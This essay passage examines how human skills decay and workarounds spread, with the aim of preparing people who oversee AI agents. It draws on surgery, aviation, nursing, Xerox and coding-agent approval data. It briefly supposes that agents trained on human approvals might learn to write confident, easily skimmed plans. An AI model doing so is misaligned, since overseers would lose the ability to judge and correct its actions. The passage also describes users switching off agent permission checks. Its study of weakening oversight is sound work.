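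A change in effort or habit seems more likely. The original paper suggested that clinicians may become less motivated and less focused when they work without the AI. In an exchange of letters about the study, Levartovsky and Kopylov cited an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance over the bowel lining when AI was helping. They worried that doctors were learning to look for the AI's markings instead of polyps. A doctor who kept that habit when working without AI would miss adenomas they were capable of recognising.

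In another letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer the term "skill reallocation". They suggest that doctors who can rely on AI to spot polyps turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing the whole bowel lining. This needn't do harm while the AI is working. But whatever skills these doctors gained elsewhere, they found fewer adenomas in the patients they examined without it. Van de Sande and colleagues accept that reallocation becomes unsafe if institutions don't preserve the skills people need when the automation is missing or wrong.

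Budzyń and two co-authors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that trials should now test whether the effect is real. They also raised the possibility that the trials that had shown AI to be helpful overstated its benefit, because the doctors in the comparison groups may have got worse at working unaided.

A Japanese centre found no such decline. It put the AI in half of its endoscopy rooms, and between 2021 and 2023 the doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved both with the AI and without it. Weaker doctors didn't improve significantly, but they didn't get worse. Neither this study nor the Polish one settles the matter, since the Japanese study covered only one centre and its doctors worked in both kinds of room. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one by Budzyń and colleagues.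 For now it is reasonable to treat that study as a warning, but not to quote its drop of six percentage points as the usual effect of using AI.

### How a firm can forget without noticing

The Polish doctors alternated between working with AI and without it. Lenharo reports that accountants whom the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila studied had instead used a non-AI automated accounting system continuously for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine parts of their work.

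It is surprising that this came as a discovery, because a person who can't do part of their job would normally find out within days. But an accountant whose software produces correct entries has no occasion to try producing them by hand. People also aren't good at predicting how they would do on a test they haven't taken, as Gillen's pilots showed. They can easily mistake recognising a correct answer, which they do every day, for being able to work it out.

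A manager has even less evidence to judge by, because the work arrives on time, is usually right, and doesn't show how much the software contributed. Asking staff doesn't help if they don't know themselves. Regulators can lack this information too. Gan and Gan cite a 2016 audit which found that the US Federal Aviation Administration was poorly placed to determine how often airline pilots flew by hand, three years after it had encouraged airlines to have pilots do so more often.

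Firms tend to plan on the belief that staff could do the work manually. A continuity document may list manual work as the fallback if the software fails, and the firm may drop training or leave a post unfilled because the software is so dependable. If nobody has checked how much of the skill is left, the firm finds out when the software fails. In a small team the fallback may be one person, who may be wrong about what they can still do.

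### Experienced software engineers

Software engineers are the group closest to overseers of AI agents, and often are the overseers, but the evidence on experienced engineers is mostly their own opinions. Many of the developers surveyed for *Hedwig* worried about losing their understanding of the code. Lenharo cites a survey in which 77% of US physicians and 70% of nurses worried about losing skills through over-reliance on AI. Such worry is widespread and may affect how willing people are to practise, but these surveys don't measure how much skill people have lost.

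Asking people whether they have already lost skill is only a little better. When Ebbatson asked, 77% of the pilots said that flying highly automated aircraft had made them worse at flying by hand, 16% saw no effect, and 7% thought they had improved. Gillen's pilots thought they were still highly skilled. These findings are compatible, since pilots can believe they have declined and still think they are good. But an airline couldn't use either answer to determine whether a given pilot could land with one engine.

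One engineer tested himself, though not under controlled conditions. In *Stack Underflow*, Malouf (2026) describes trying a coding test after more than a decade as a programmer, when AI agents were doing much of his work at a large technology company. The problem was simple, and he could have explained or even taught the solution, but he couldn't write the code and gave up. He writes that "the muscles of execution had withered", though he still understood how to design software at a high level.

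Casner and colleagues saw the reverse in pilots, who could still work the controls but lost track of the flight. Malouf's evidence is one man's account of one evening, and he didn't test the half of his skill that he thought had survived. Describing a textbook solution is very different from finding out why a payment system drops one transaction in ten thousand. He also admits to pasting colleagues' technical questions into his agent and passing on the answers, so he may be getting less practice at judgement than he realises.

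In a randomised trial at Anthropic, engineers who used an AI assistant scored lower on a quiz afterwards than those who didn't. The quiz tested what they had learned from a new task, so the trial can't show whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

### What this implies for overseers

The evidence is fairly consistent that thinking skills fade faster than manual skills. The 1998 meta-analysis, the four-month experiment of 1971 and the 747 simulator study all support this. The finding is of limited help to overseers, because almost all of their work is thinking. Writing a function from memory depends on recall, even if it may feel like manual work to a programmer. The routine tasks that the accountants forgot also depended on recall. Malouf's experience is therefore not much of an exception.

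There is little evidence on which kinds of thinking go first. The best is still the study of the 16 pilots, who were better at noticing a fault than at diagnosing it, and better at operating the navigation equipment than at keeping track of where they were. Diagnosis and judgement therefore seem more at risk than routine execution, which fits how automation changes a job. Pilots who monitor a computer still see the instruments all day, but they rarely have to explain a reading that makes no sense. Similarly, an overseer who approves agents' fixes still reads code but seldom has to find a cause alone. However, people in the workplace studies kept some complex skills better than simple ones, so a team would be unwise to assume that its routine knowledge will last without practice.

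None of these studies tested people who oversee AI agents, and none provides a rate of skill loss that can be applied to them. Gan and Gan note that no evidence from medicine or aviation directly shows that a change in someone's practice altered their later ability to find errors unaided. They propose following people over time, recording the work they still do themselves and repeatedly testing what they can detect, but no one has yet done this with overseers. The finding that people lost half of what they had gained from training within six and a half months may not apply to overseers, because it comes from physical skills that people had more or less stopped using. An overseer's ability to diagnose a fault could last much longer or fail much sooner.

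## How do newcomers learn to diagnose when agents take the easy cases?

The pilots and doctors in those studies had once been good at the skills they may have been losing. Someone who joins a team after AI agents have taken over the routine faults may never become good at diagnosis. This never-skilling is easier to study than skill loss among experts, because a researcher can give people something new to learn, let half of them use AI, and then test everyone without it. The results so far depend a lot on how people used the AI.

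### Starting at the edge of the work

The standard account of how people learn a trade on the job is *Situated Learning* (1991), by Jean Lave and Etienne Wenger. They called the process legitimate peripheral participation. New Learning Online's *Lave and Wenger on Situated Learning* describes it as immersion in a community until the newcomer has absorbed its ways of acting and understanding. Newcomers start at the periphery, with simple, low-risk tasks that the group needs done. Their participation is legitimate because established members accept that they belong. As they improve, they get harder tasks that are more central to the work.

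One of the book's examples is tailors in West Africa. A passage quoted in the online essay *5.4 Form of the Master* describes how their apprentices learn the steps of making a garment in reverse order. They start with the finishing, then learn the sewing, and learn to cut the cloth last. An apprentice can redo a badly sewn button, but a bad cut may ruin the cloth. An apprentice finishing a pair of trousers also sees how a competent tailor put them together.

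The repairers in Kampala who mostly replace screens and batteries also do this kind of easy work. A beginner who can change a screen earns the shop some money, and may then be there when a hard job comes in.

Easy cases justify a learner's presence and teach what an ordinary fault looks like. A technician who has cleared fifty ordinary paper jams is likely to notice when the next one behaves differently. AI agents tend to take the easy cases first because those are the ones they handle most reliably. People get the cases the agents couldn't fix, so newcomers start with hard faults before they have learned to recognize ordinary ones.

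Reviewing agents' finished work may not teach newcomers the way nearly finished garments taught the tailors' apprentices. The apprentices did some of the sewing, while a reviewer can approve a fix without proposing a cause. Developers often seem to skip that step. *Programming by Chat* (2026), an analysis of 11,579 AI-assisted coding sessions, found that developers often reported failures but rarely suggested what in the code had caused them. They often typed only a short message such as "still not working" and left the diagnosis to the assistant.

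In a survey for *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported finding and fixing bugs about as much with AI as without it. But they said that with AI they did less stepping through code with a debugger and less talking through problems with colleagues. Orr's technicians had learned a great deal from that kind of talk.

Working alongside experts isn't always enough either. Talking About Organizations, a podcast about management research, describes the book's case of meat cutters as a cautionary tale about how the gap in power between experienced and inexperienced workers can hinder learning. Experienced workers usually decide which tasks a newcomer gets, and they may have good reasons for keeping the interesting ones.

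### When the surgeon no longer needs a second pair of hands

Matt Beane, an organisational ethnographer, saw this happen in surgery. For *Shadow Learning* (2019), he spent two years comparing how residents (surgeons in training) learned traditional open surgery and robotic surgery. His fieldwork covered 94 operations, lasting 478 hours, at five hospitals, according to his article *Medical training in the robotics age leaves tomorrow's surgeons short on skills* (2022). He then interviewed senior surgeons at 13 more teaching hospitals, and residents those surgeons considered high-performing or average.

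*Learning to Work With Intelligent Machines* (Beane, 2020) describes a senior resident, Kristen, in two prostate operations six months apart. In the first, an open operation, Kristen and the attending surgeon, the senior doctor in charge, both have their hands in the patient, and Kristen leads. She lets a junior resident do the last line of stitches. In the second, the attending surgeon controls a four-armed robot from a console 15 feet away. He can do the whole procedure without her, and mostly does, because Kristen would be slower and make more mistakes. She will be lucky to operate for more than 15 minutes in four hours. If she makes a mistake, he can take back control by tapping a screen.

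Open surgery usually took four hands, so the surgeon needed the trainee. With the robot, "the trainee was optional", Beane says in UC Santa Barbara's *Shining a Light on Shadow Learning* (2020), and residents got ten to twenty times less practice. The practice was also worse, because surgeons kept correcting residents in front of everyone and taking over the controls. *Is Robotic Surgery Highlighting Critical Gaps in Resident Training?* (2018) also lists surgeons' reduced dependence on assistants as an obstacle to training.

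The robot in these operations made no decisions, but trainees still lost practice because it let an expert work alone. An AI agent could deprive junior overseers of practice in the same way, even if it were poor at diagnosis, because a senior overseer with several agents no longer needs another person to do the routine work.

A minority of residents became competent anyway through what Beane calls shadow learning, which went against the norms of medical training but which hospitals neither forbade nor punished. Some specialised in robotics early, often in medical school, at the expense of their general training. Some rehearsed alone with simulators and recordings, and one watched an hour-long video about 200 times. Others found ways to operate with little supervision, near the limit of their ability. Urology residents, for example, rotated into departments where senior surgeons knew less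 about robotic surgery and so were less able to spot poor work.

These ways of learning had drawbacks. Beane's data suggested that the early specialists would not be ready if a surgeon nicked a vein during a robotic operation, when the team may have to undock the robot quickly and open the patient up. Many of the public videos showed operations in which nothing went wrong, so they taught little about recovering from mistakes. The residents who operated with little supervision did learn to recover, but they were learning on patients. And because so few residents succeeded in learning in any of these ways, the supply of experts fell relative to demand.

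Beane's study can't establish that shadow learning made these residents good, since the most talented and ambitious residents may have been the most likely to seek it out. The evidence that residents lost practice is stronger, because he observed it directly. Hospitals still haven't fully solved the problem. A surgical curriculum from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2025) lets the attending surgeon decide what the resident does at the console. Porterfield, Podolsky and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Resident Training in Robotic Surgery*, write that surgeons have not agreed on a universal training pathway.

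Beane also describes a more encouraging case, from Callen Anthony's research at an investment bank. Junior analysts there had increasingly been pulling reports from software and passing them to senior partners, who did the analysis. In one group, juniors and seniors ignored this arrangement and did the analysis together. The work went more slowly, and the juniors made mistakes that were hard to catch, but they learned how the whole valuation worked. The group also discovered that software packages it had treated as interchangeable sometimes gave valuations of the same company that differed by billions of dollars, which perhaps nobody would have noticed under the more efficient arrangement.

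### Learning a library with an AI assistant

Beane's residents lacked practice because someone else did the work. Developers can also miss out on practice while nominally doing the work themselves, if they leave the thinking to an AI assistant. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in the randomised trial at Anthropic. Their 52 developers all used Python regularly, but none had used Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so most were experienced programmers learning a new library.

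The developers had up to 35 minutes to complete two short tasks with Trio. In one, they wrote a timer that printed every passing second while other functions ran. Half of them could use an AI assistant, which would write the complete solution if they asked. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used. The quiz included reading code and debugging.

The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average, or roughly 50% against 65%. They weren't significantly faster, though all of them finished and four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time. The gap was widest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because developers without AI ran into more errors (a median of three, against one) and had to resolve them alone. Some of those errors were specific to Trio, such as calling a function without the instruction to wait for its result, which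 is hard to fix without learning how the library works.

Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings of the AI group and found six ways of using the assistant.

| What the developers did | Number of people | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the AI's code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
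| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then had the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly had the AI debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The developers who had the AI do their debugging learned the least and took the longest. Overseers do something uncomfortably similar when they ask an agent what went wrong and ask again when the fix fails. The seven developers who asked the AI only about concepts ran into many errors, fixed them, and scored about as well as people who had no AI. But the groups are tiny, and the developers chose how to work, so the high scorers may just have been more skilled or more motivated. Anthropic's summary of the trial makes no causal claim about these patterns.

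The trial also lasted only about an hour, with the quiz straight afterwards, so it doesn't show what people would have learned over months. It tested a chat assistant, and Shen and Tamkin expect people to learn even less with agents, because agents require less of them.

### Why do some people keep what they practised?

A larger study of schoolchildren found a similar gap between doing well with AI and learning from it. *When AI Builds Skill, and When It Erodes It* (Tsipursky, 2026) describes a field experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues in which nearly 1,000 high-school students practised maths. Some used an open chatbot that could supply answers, others used an AI tutor designed to make them work on the problem, and a control group had ordinary classroom practice. During practice, students with the chatbot scored 48% higher than the control group, and those with the tutor scored 127%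 higher.

The students then took an exam without AI. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% worse than the control group. Those who had used the tutor scored about the same as the control group, despite having done far better in practice. A team that judges trainee overseers by how many faults they clear with an agent's help could overestimate how well they would do without it.

Evidence from customer service points the other way. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support workers at a firm that introduced an AI assistant to suggest replies during live conversations. The workers resolved 15% more issues an hour on average, and newer and less skilled workers gained most. When the assistant went down, workers who had used it kept some of their gains, and the less experienced ones had apparently picked up ways of communicating from stronger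 colleagues. The study covers one firm and one kind of work, and an outage is a less reliable test than a randomised exam, but the results are direct evidence that people can learn from AI suggestions while doing a real job.

Other workers have not kept their gains. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI enabled non-technical consultants to do data-science tasks. The consultants lost the extra ability when they lost access to the tool, so the researchers compared the AI to an exoskeleton. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled experiments repeatedly find better performance with AI and flat or lower ability without it, and that the outcome varies substantially with how people interact with the AI. It doesn't conclude that AI is eroding learning at scale, because nobody is measuring that.

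Tsipursky suggests that the difference depends on what people have to do with the advice. A support worker who revises a suggested reply sees how the customer reacts and then handles another case, whereas a student who copies a solution can skip the practice. This hypothesis fits most of the results, but no study has tested it by varying only what people have to do with the advice.

A support worker can learn a good phrase by using it and watching the customer calm down, but an overseer who accepts an agent's fix sees only that the system works again. A Xerox technician saw the same thing after replacing a copier's parts without working out which one had failed. The outcome can correct an overseer's idea of the cause only if the overseer had one. Developers without AI had to guess why their code had failed, change something and run it again, so they were forming and testing hypotheses even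 if they didn't think of it that way.

Some evidence suggests that people learn more when AI withholds the answer. *Exploring the Design Space of Cognitive Engagement Techniques with AI-Generated Code* (2024) cites experiments on nutrition decisions in which people learned more from AI explanations that came without a recommendation, because they had to draw their own conclusions. But in Shen and Tamkin's trial, which identified six ways of using AI, the highest average score came from people who took the AI's code first and questioned it afterwards. Only two people did this, so the evidence is weak, but thinking the problem through may matter more than doing so before seeing the answer.

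Another reason for trainees to attempt a diagnosis before seeing the AI's explanation is that the explanation may be wrong. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) uses the term mis-skilling for acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning. It cites an experiment in which misleading AI explanations made medical students less accurate at diagnosis than students who had no explanation. The misled students' confidence also stopped tracking whether they were right. A trainee who always starts from the agent's account could pick up its mistakes in the same way.

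### A trainee overseer's first faults

Suppose the finance department reports that one supplier's total for March is £8,000 too high. The AI agent that imports the invoices has investigated and written an explanation, and a senior overseer has checked it. The overseer gives the case to a trainee but hides the agent's explanation.

The trainee first writes down the possible causes and the evidence each would have left. If the agent imported a file twice, some invoice numbers should appear twice. If it recorded a credit note (a document that reduces what the company owes) as an ordinary invoice, every number should appear once, but one amount should have the wrong sign. The trainee also writes down that a duplicate import seems more likely.

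The trainee then looks at the evidence and finds that no invoice number appears twice, so their first choice was wrong. They also find that the agent added a £4,000 credit note it should have subtracted, which would make the total too high by twice that amount, exactly £8,000. The trainee corrects the sign in a copy of the data, and the total comes out right.

The trainee now reads the agent's explanation for the first time. The agent also traced the error to the credit note, but it adds that the supplier had changed its document layout, and that the words "credit note" now appear in a part of the page the agent doesn't read. The trainee hadn't thought of this, but can check it, because the agent should have made the same mistake with any other credit notes in the new layout.

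If the trainee had started with the explanation, it would probably have seemed obvious, and they wouldn't have found out that their first guess was wrong. The written prediction matters because beginners are poor judges of their own performance. Tsim and colleagues cite a study in which at least 95% of 157 first-year medical students overestimated how well they had done with simulated patients.

No one has yet tested this sequence on overseers. In *Agentic Skill Decay*, Osmani (2026) gives new engineers similar advice from his own experience. He recommends that they form a hypothesis before prompting an agent and try to predict what might fail. He also observes that people have little reason to reflect on a task that goes smoothly. That is a reason to give trainee overseers cases where their first guess is likely to be wrong, once they can manage the straightforward ones.

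With agents, unlike surgical robots, a trainee can work on a case that has already been handled. The agent repairs the live system, and the trainee diagnoses the fault from a copy of the data saved before the repair. The team gets practice on easy cases, and no one in finance has to wait. But the repair doesn't depend on the trainee's answer, so the trainee is as optional as the residents were, and a busy team will be tempted to drop the exercise. Beane recommends letting learners struggle in real work, where they can make mistakes and recover from them. So as the trainee improves, the team could keep some live faults away from the agent when an hour's delay would do little harm, and act on the trainee's diagnosis once a senior overseer has reviewed it.

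The team should also hide the agent's explanation rather than rely on the trainee to ignore it. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did in the second, after stricter warnings. They were paid online workers with little at stake, but a trainee with other work waiting is tempted in much the same way. The software could easily show the explanation only after the trainee has entered a prediction and the evidence for it.

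## How do workaround cultures form, and what do they hide?

Some participants in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies used AI after the researchers had told them not to. They were getting round a rule that was in their way. At work, people more often get round a procedure because it doesn't work. A workaround is the unofficial way they get the job done instead. It becomes part of a team's culture once newcomers learn it as the normal way to work and nobody expects anyone to fix the procedure.

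Suppose a runbook tells overseers to restart the invoice import whenever it fails, and one day restarting doesn't help. An overseer finds that deleting a temporary file fixes the problem and mentions it at lunch. Within a month, the whole team deletes the file whenever the import fails. Because imports finish on time, the manager has no reason to ask about the runbook, and the overseers have no reason to update a document they no longer use. A new overseer learns about the file only if a colleague mentions it, and nobody has found out why the file stops the import.

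### Two sets of books at Xerox

All of this happened at Xerox after the company adopted directive documentation. According to Brand, managers took good service to mean uniform service, and uniform service to mean following the manual. To keep their jobs, technicians had to pretend that the manual was enough.

One technician told a PARC researcher that he never wrote notes in his manual, because they might suggest he was giving nonstandard service. He then brought out a cheat sheet of recent tips for difficult faults. The researcher called this keeping "two sets of books", one to show quality inspectors and one for doing the job well.

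An inspector would have found a clean manual and a working copier, and could reasonably have concluded that the manual worked. So every repair that technicians made in their own way counted in the manual's favour. Researchers at PARC thought Xerox would have lost its customers if technicians had stopped where the manual's diagnosis stopped and followed its catch-all advice to replace the machine. The researchers were on the technicians' side and nobody tested their claim, but it's hard to see how Xerox could have afforded the replacements.

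Even after technicians began sharing much of this knowledge openly through Eureka, a database of their tips, Xerox did not update its manuals. The company had a reviewed list of faults that the manuals didn't cover, but no formal process for adding this information to them.

### Why nurses didn't report what they fixed

The technician hid the cheat sheet from inspectors. Nurses who fixed everyday problems had less to hide, but they rarely reported the problems either. *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures* (Tucker and Edmondson, 2003) reports on 239 hours of observing 26 nurses at nine hospitals, followed by interviews with 12 nurses. The study recorded 194 failures. Twenty-eight were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medication for a whole shift. The other 166 were problems, in which something a nurse needed was missing, broken or wrong, or something got in the way of the task.

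Nurses handled 93% of the problems by doing only what they needed to do to continue caring for the patient. They drew someone's attention to the cause only 7% of the time, even though Tucker and Edmondson counted just mentioning the problem to a manager as doing so.

One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit, so that colleagues would have some too. The patients got clean beds, but the other unit had less linen, and the people who supplied the linen didn't learn that they were sending too little. Nurses lost an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift to failures like this, but each one probably seemed too small to report.

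These nurses worked hard. Nine out of ten of those the researchers followed for a whole shift stayed late without pay, by 45 minutes on average. They took pride in coping, and 70% of those interviewed believed their manager expected them to deal with daily disruptions alone. One nurse expected to be told "Solve it yourself" after raising any small problem. The nurses were also too busy to look into causes. When they needed help, they tended to ask people they were close to rather than those best placed to correct the problem.

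Tucker and Edmondson call the result an illusory equilibrium. Each quick fix removes the obstacle, so things seem balanced, but the fixes use up the time and energy nurses need to deal with the causes, and some nurses eventually burn out. The evidence on burnout is weaker than the counts because it comes from a few interviews and a diagram of how the causes might fit together. A third of the observation also took place at one small hospital. But the researchers had sought out hospitals known for excellent nursing, so poor staff can't easily explain what they found.

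Overseers can easily fall into the same pattern. An overseer who corrects an agent's figures by hand every Friday without telling anyone gives finance a good report, but leaves the manager thinking the agent gets them right.

### Records that look right

Quiet fixes often leave no record, and even where a system keeps records, as hospital barcode systems do, these can be misleading. Before giving a medicine, the nurse scans the patient's wristband and the package, and a computer checks that the patient, drug, dose, route and time are right. *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues, 2008) identified 15 types of workaround and 31 probable causes in a study of five hospitals between 2003 and 2006. The researchers watched nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, helped one hospital analyse how the process could fail, and examined the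 computer logs.

Many of the causes were mundane. Patients chewed or soaked their wristbands, and some computer carts didn't fit through the doors of patients' rooms. Some barcodes wouldn't scan because they were covered by a label reminding staff to scan them. When batteries began to fail, staff kept the equipment charging all the time, which made the batteries fail sooner. One hospital group eventually had to replace them all.

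Some staff stuck copies of patients' barcodes on doorframes or carts and scanned those. This might avoid waking a patient, but the computer then recorded that someone had confirmed the patient's identity when nobody had. A manager reading the record couldn't have distinguished these scans from real identity checks.

The logs also often failed to show what needed repair. Over one month at four of the hospitals, staff overrode the medication scan for 10.3% of about 308,000 doses. For about three-quarters of these overrides (24,620 of 31,772), the recorded reason was only that something wouldn't scan. It didn't indicate whether the barcode, the scanner or something else was at fault.

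Koppel and colleagues didn't measure how many patients received the wrong medicine as a result, and an override isn't always a workaround. The scanners also did some good. In one year at the same four hospitals, 23,828 alerts apparently led staff to change what they were about to do.

Staff often reported the workarounds, committees discussed them, and vendors knew about many. But responsibility for the systems was spread across many units, and people trusted the technology. A more recent review, *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies*, still found that a poor fit between the technology and clinical work could easily undermine the benefits.

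People can also work around the reporting system. *Nurses’ workarounds in acute healthcare settings*, a research review, mentions a study in which nurses avoided reporting errors by redefining what counted as an error. Managers who judged the hospital's safety by the number of reports would have thought it was improving.

### How an exception becomes the standard

People usually adopt a workaround as an exception. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how exceptions become the standard in her 1996 book on the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed to contain hot gas at a joint in one of the booster rockets.

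Engineers had seen gas erode O-rings on shuttle flights before the Challenger disaster. In Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy*, Vaughan recalls that engineers ran tests after the first damage and thought they understood the cause. The next launch went well, but the damage returned after a few more launches. Each time, a second O-ring held. NASA waived its requirements for the seals rather than halt the programme to redesign the joint. Engineers also added heat-resistant putty, and the shuttle's safe returns made the fixes seem to work, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

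Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. At each review, people compared the latest damage with what the previous review had accepted, when they should have compared it with the original requirement. Each step was small, so nobody noticed how far the standard had moved. Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes Vaughan's description, "an incremental descent into poor judgment". Vaughan considered whether managers had knowingly broken the rules, and concluded that the engineering analysis and the successful flights had convinced them it was safe to fly.

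In *System Effects*, Vaughan adds that NASA treated the shuttle as an operational vehicle although it was still experimental. Many parts behaved unexpectedly on every mission, so O-ring damage didn't stand out as a warning. The foam that came loose on launches before the shuttle Columbia was lost in 2003 didn't stand out either.

Unlike the Xerox technician with the cheat sheet, NASA's engineers hid nothing. They reviewed the damage and officially accepted it, so openness alone doesn't stop a standard from loosening. Because Vaughan's cases ended in disaster, we can't use them to learn how often organisations tolerate small departures from the rules without harm.

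A team might let an agent make changes of up to 20 lines without review, then raise the limit to 50 lines after a month without problems, and later to 200. Each increase looks modest compared with the previous limit. If the team has written down why it chose 20, someone can ask whether the reason still holds.

### The people who make AI work

Workarounds also make AI systems useful in the first place. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* (Lee, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) gives a project member's first-person account of one at a university. The project was meant to let non-technical staff ask Microsoft's Copilot about spending from a staff development fund. But the transaction log would exceed 35,000 rows a year for a single faculty, more than the model could take in at once. The project stalled until the narrator wrote a script that condensed the data into short reports for Copilot to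 read.

Writing the script was the easier part. The narrator also had to reassure colleagues who feared for their jobs. The narrator describes a manager who publicly questioned the narrator's job title and a senior leader who insisted that the project cost nothing. Bureaucracy delayed the work for months until a senior academic stepped in.

The resulting system worked, but the university's IT governance didn't cover it. The project was meant to make non-technical staff less dependent on technical colleagues, but now they depended on a script that one of those colleagues had written privately. A script that summarises data also has to leave things out, and the staff using Copilot might not know what was missing.

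We have only the narrator's side. The manager had earlier suggested connecting a related project to a centrally managed system, which the narrator took as an attempt to bog the project down. The manager may also have worried about who would maintain it after its author left.

*Patchwork*, based on observation and interviews at two US waste-handling sites during the COVID-19 pandemic, found frontline workers constantly adjusting, troubleshooting and repairing AI and robotic systems. It uses "patchwork" to mean the human labour that fills the gap between what AI is meant to do and what it actually does. A related article on airport cleaning and recycling, by Spektor, Rodriguez and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Essential Labor*, notes that such work mostly happens out of sight. Travellers who see a clean floor may well credit the machine rather than the workers.

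Roosevelt Forward's *Patchwork Nation* (2025) extends the idea to office work, such as catching mistranslations in applications for permits and benefits. Companies use these corrections to improve their models, so this patchwork helps fix the system, unlike the Xerox tips, which never fixed the manuals. But Roosevelt Forward objects that designers present the work as temporary while the technology's problems persist. *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals*, a Dutch study of nurses, also uses the word "temporary", defining workarounds as informal, temporary ways of handling exceptions. In practice, such fixes tend to last until someone deals with the cause.

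### Approving without looking

People who use coding agents work around oversight itself. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, long asked users by default to approve commands and file changes. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. At that time, users accepted 93% of the requests. That share had risen to 97% by August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

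In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. These results are better evidence that people have stopped checking requests than a high approval rate is, since most requests are harmless and a careful user would approve them too.

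The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a developer at work. Anthropic also had a product to promote, an automated check that blocked 89% of the same commands. But low stakes can't easily explain why testers caught fewer dangerous commands as the session went on, because the stakes didn't change.

Users do seem to pay attention to bigger questions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3% of individual requests. Some users probably reject a plan only because they want something else, but they must still have read it.

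Many people stop an agent's permission requests from appearing. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users of Claude Code had written a standing rule to let certain commands run without asking, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. A company can therefore believe that a person approves every command, as its policy requires, when its developers have turned off the requests.

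Mitchell and colleagues argue that this kind of oversight is too demanding. Users have to do their own task while following the agent's plan, judging whether every step is safe and foreseeing what might go wrong. If so, broad permissions are a predictable response to a badly designed procedure. They may even improve oversight in some cases. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but also interrupted the agent more often. Users may make better use of their attention by watching for trouble and stepping in than by answering every request. However, the number of interruptions doesn't show whether people step in at the right moments.

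Careless approvals could also affect the agents. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers treat approval as a sign of success and train models on it, agents may learn to write confident plans that are easy to skim. They haven't shown that this has happened.

Anthropic, which designed the approval procedure, could see from its own data how people were getting round the requests. To try to fix the procedure, it began making the automated check the default in August 2026. The software company Gusto had adopted the check because permission fatigue was pushing its engineers towards skipping checks altogether. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and the agent returns to asking for approval if the check blocks it three times in a row or 20 times in a session. Users will then have to judge an unusual case after less practice with ordinary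 ones, the difficulty Bainbridge described in plant operators.

### Telling a useful workaround from a dangerous one

Koppel and colleagues concluded that a workaround can be beneficial, neutral or dangerous, so it makes no sense for a team to ban them all or leave them all alone. Workarounds often contain knowledge that the official procedure lacks. If Xerox had confiscated the cheat sheets, it would have lost some of its best information about its own machines. Some surgical residents became competent only through shadow learning, which went against the norms of their training. But a workaround also hides the fault that made it necessary, and may leave only one person who understands it.

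The most useful test of a workaround is whether it still achieves what the official step was for. It also matters whether anyone would notice a failure in time to fix it, and who could take over if the person who devised the workaround left.

| Workaround | Does it still achieve the purpose? | Would anyone notice a failure? | Who could take it over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician's private cheat sheet | Yes, if the tips are right | Usually, because the copier would fail again | Nobody, until the technician shares it |
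| Linen taken from another unit | For these patients, but perhaps not for the other unit's | The other unit might run short without knowing why | Any nurse |
| A patient's barcode scanned from a doorframe | No, because nobody has checked the patient | Possibly only after the patient had received the wrong medicine | Any nurse |
| A script that condenses data for Copilot | Mostly, but it leaves out detail | Not if the answers look plausible | Its author, or someone who can read the code |
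| Standing permission for an agent to run almost anything | Only if something else checks the commands | Perhaps too late to undo the damage | Anyone who knows the rule exists |

The answers depend on the setting. Letting an agent rerun the invoice import freely on a copy of the data is probably harmless, because the team can throw the copy away. Letting it do the same on the live accounts could cause a supplier to be paid twice.

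The answers can also change over time, so a team should repeat the test against the original limit, which NASA failed to do with its O-rings. If a workaround defeats the purpose of a check and its effects can't be undone, the team should stop it immediately, even if the work slows down. It can usually tolerate other workarounds until it has fixed the procedure. If the team bans a workaround while its cause remains, people will probably find another and may be less willing to talk about it.

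### Bringing workarounds into the open

Managers often find out about workarounds only after something has gone wrong, when people have the most reason to keep quiet. Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers spend part of every shift where the work happens, admit their own mistakes, and act on what staff tell them. The last may be the hardest. One nurse said colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

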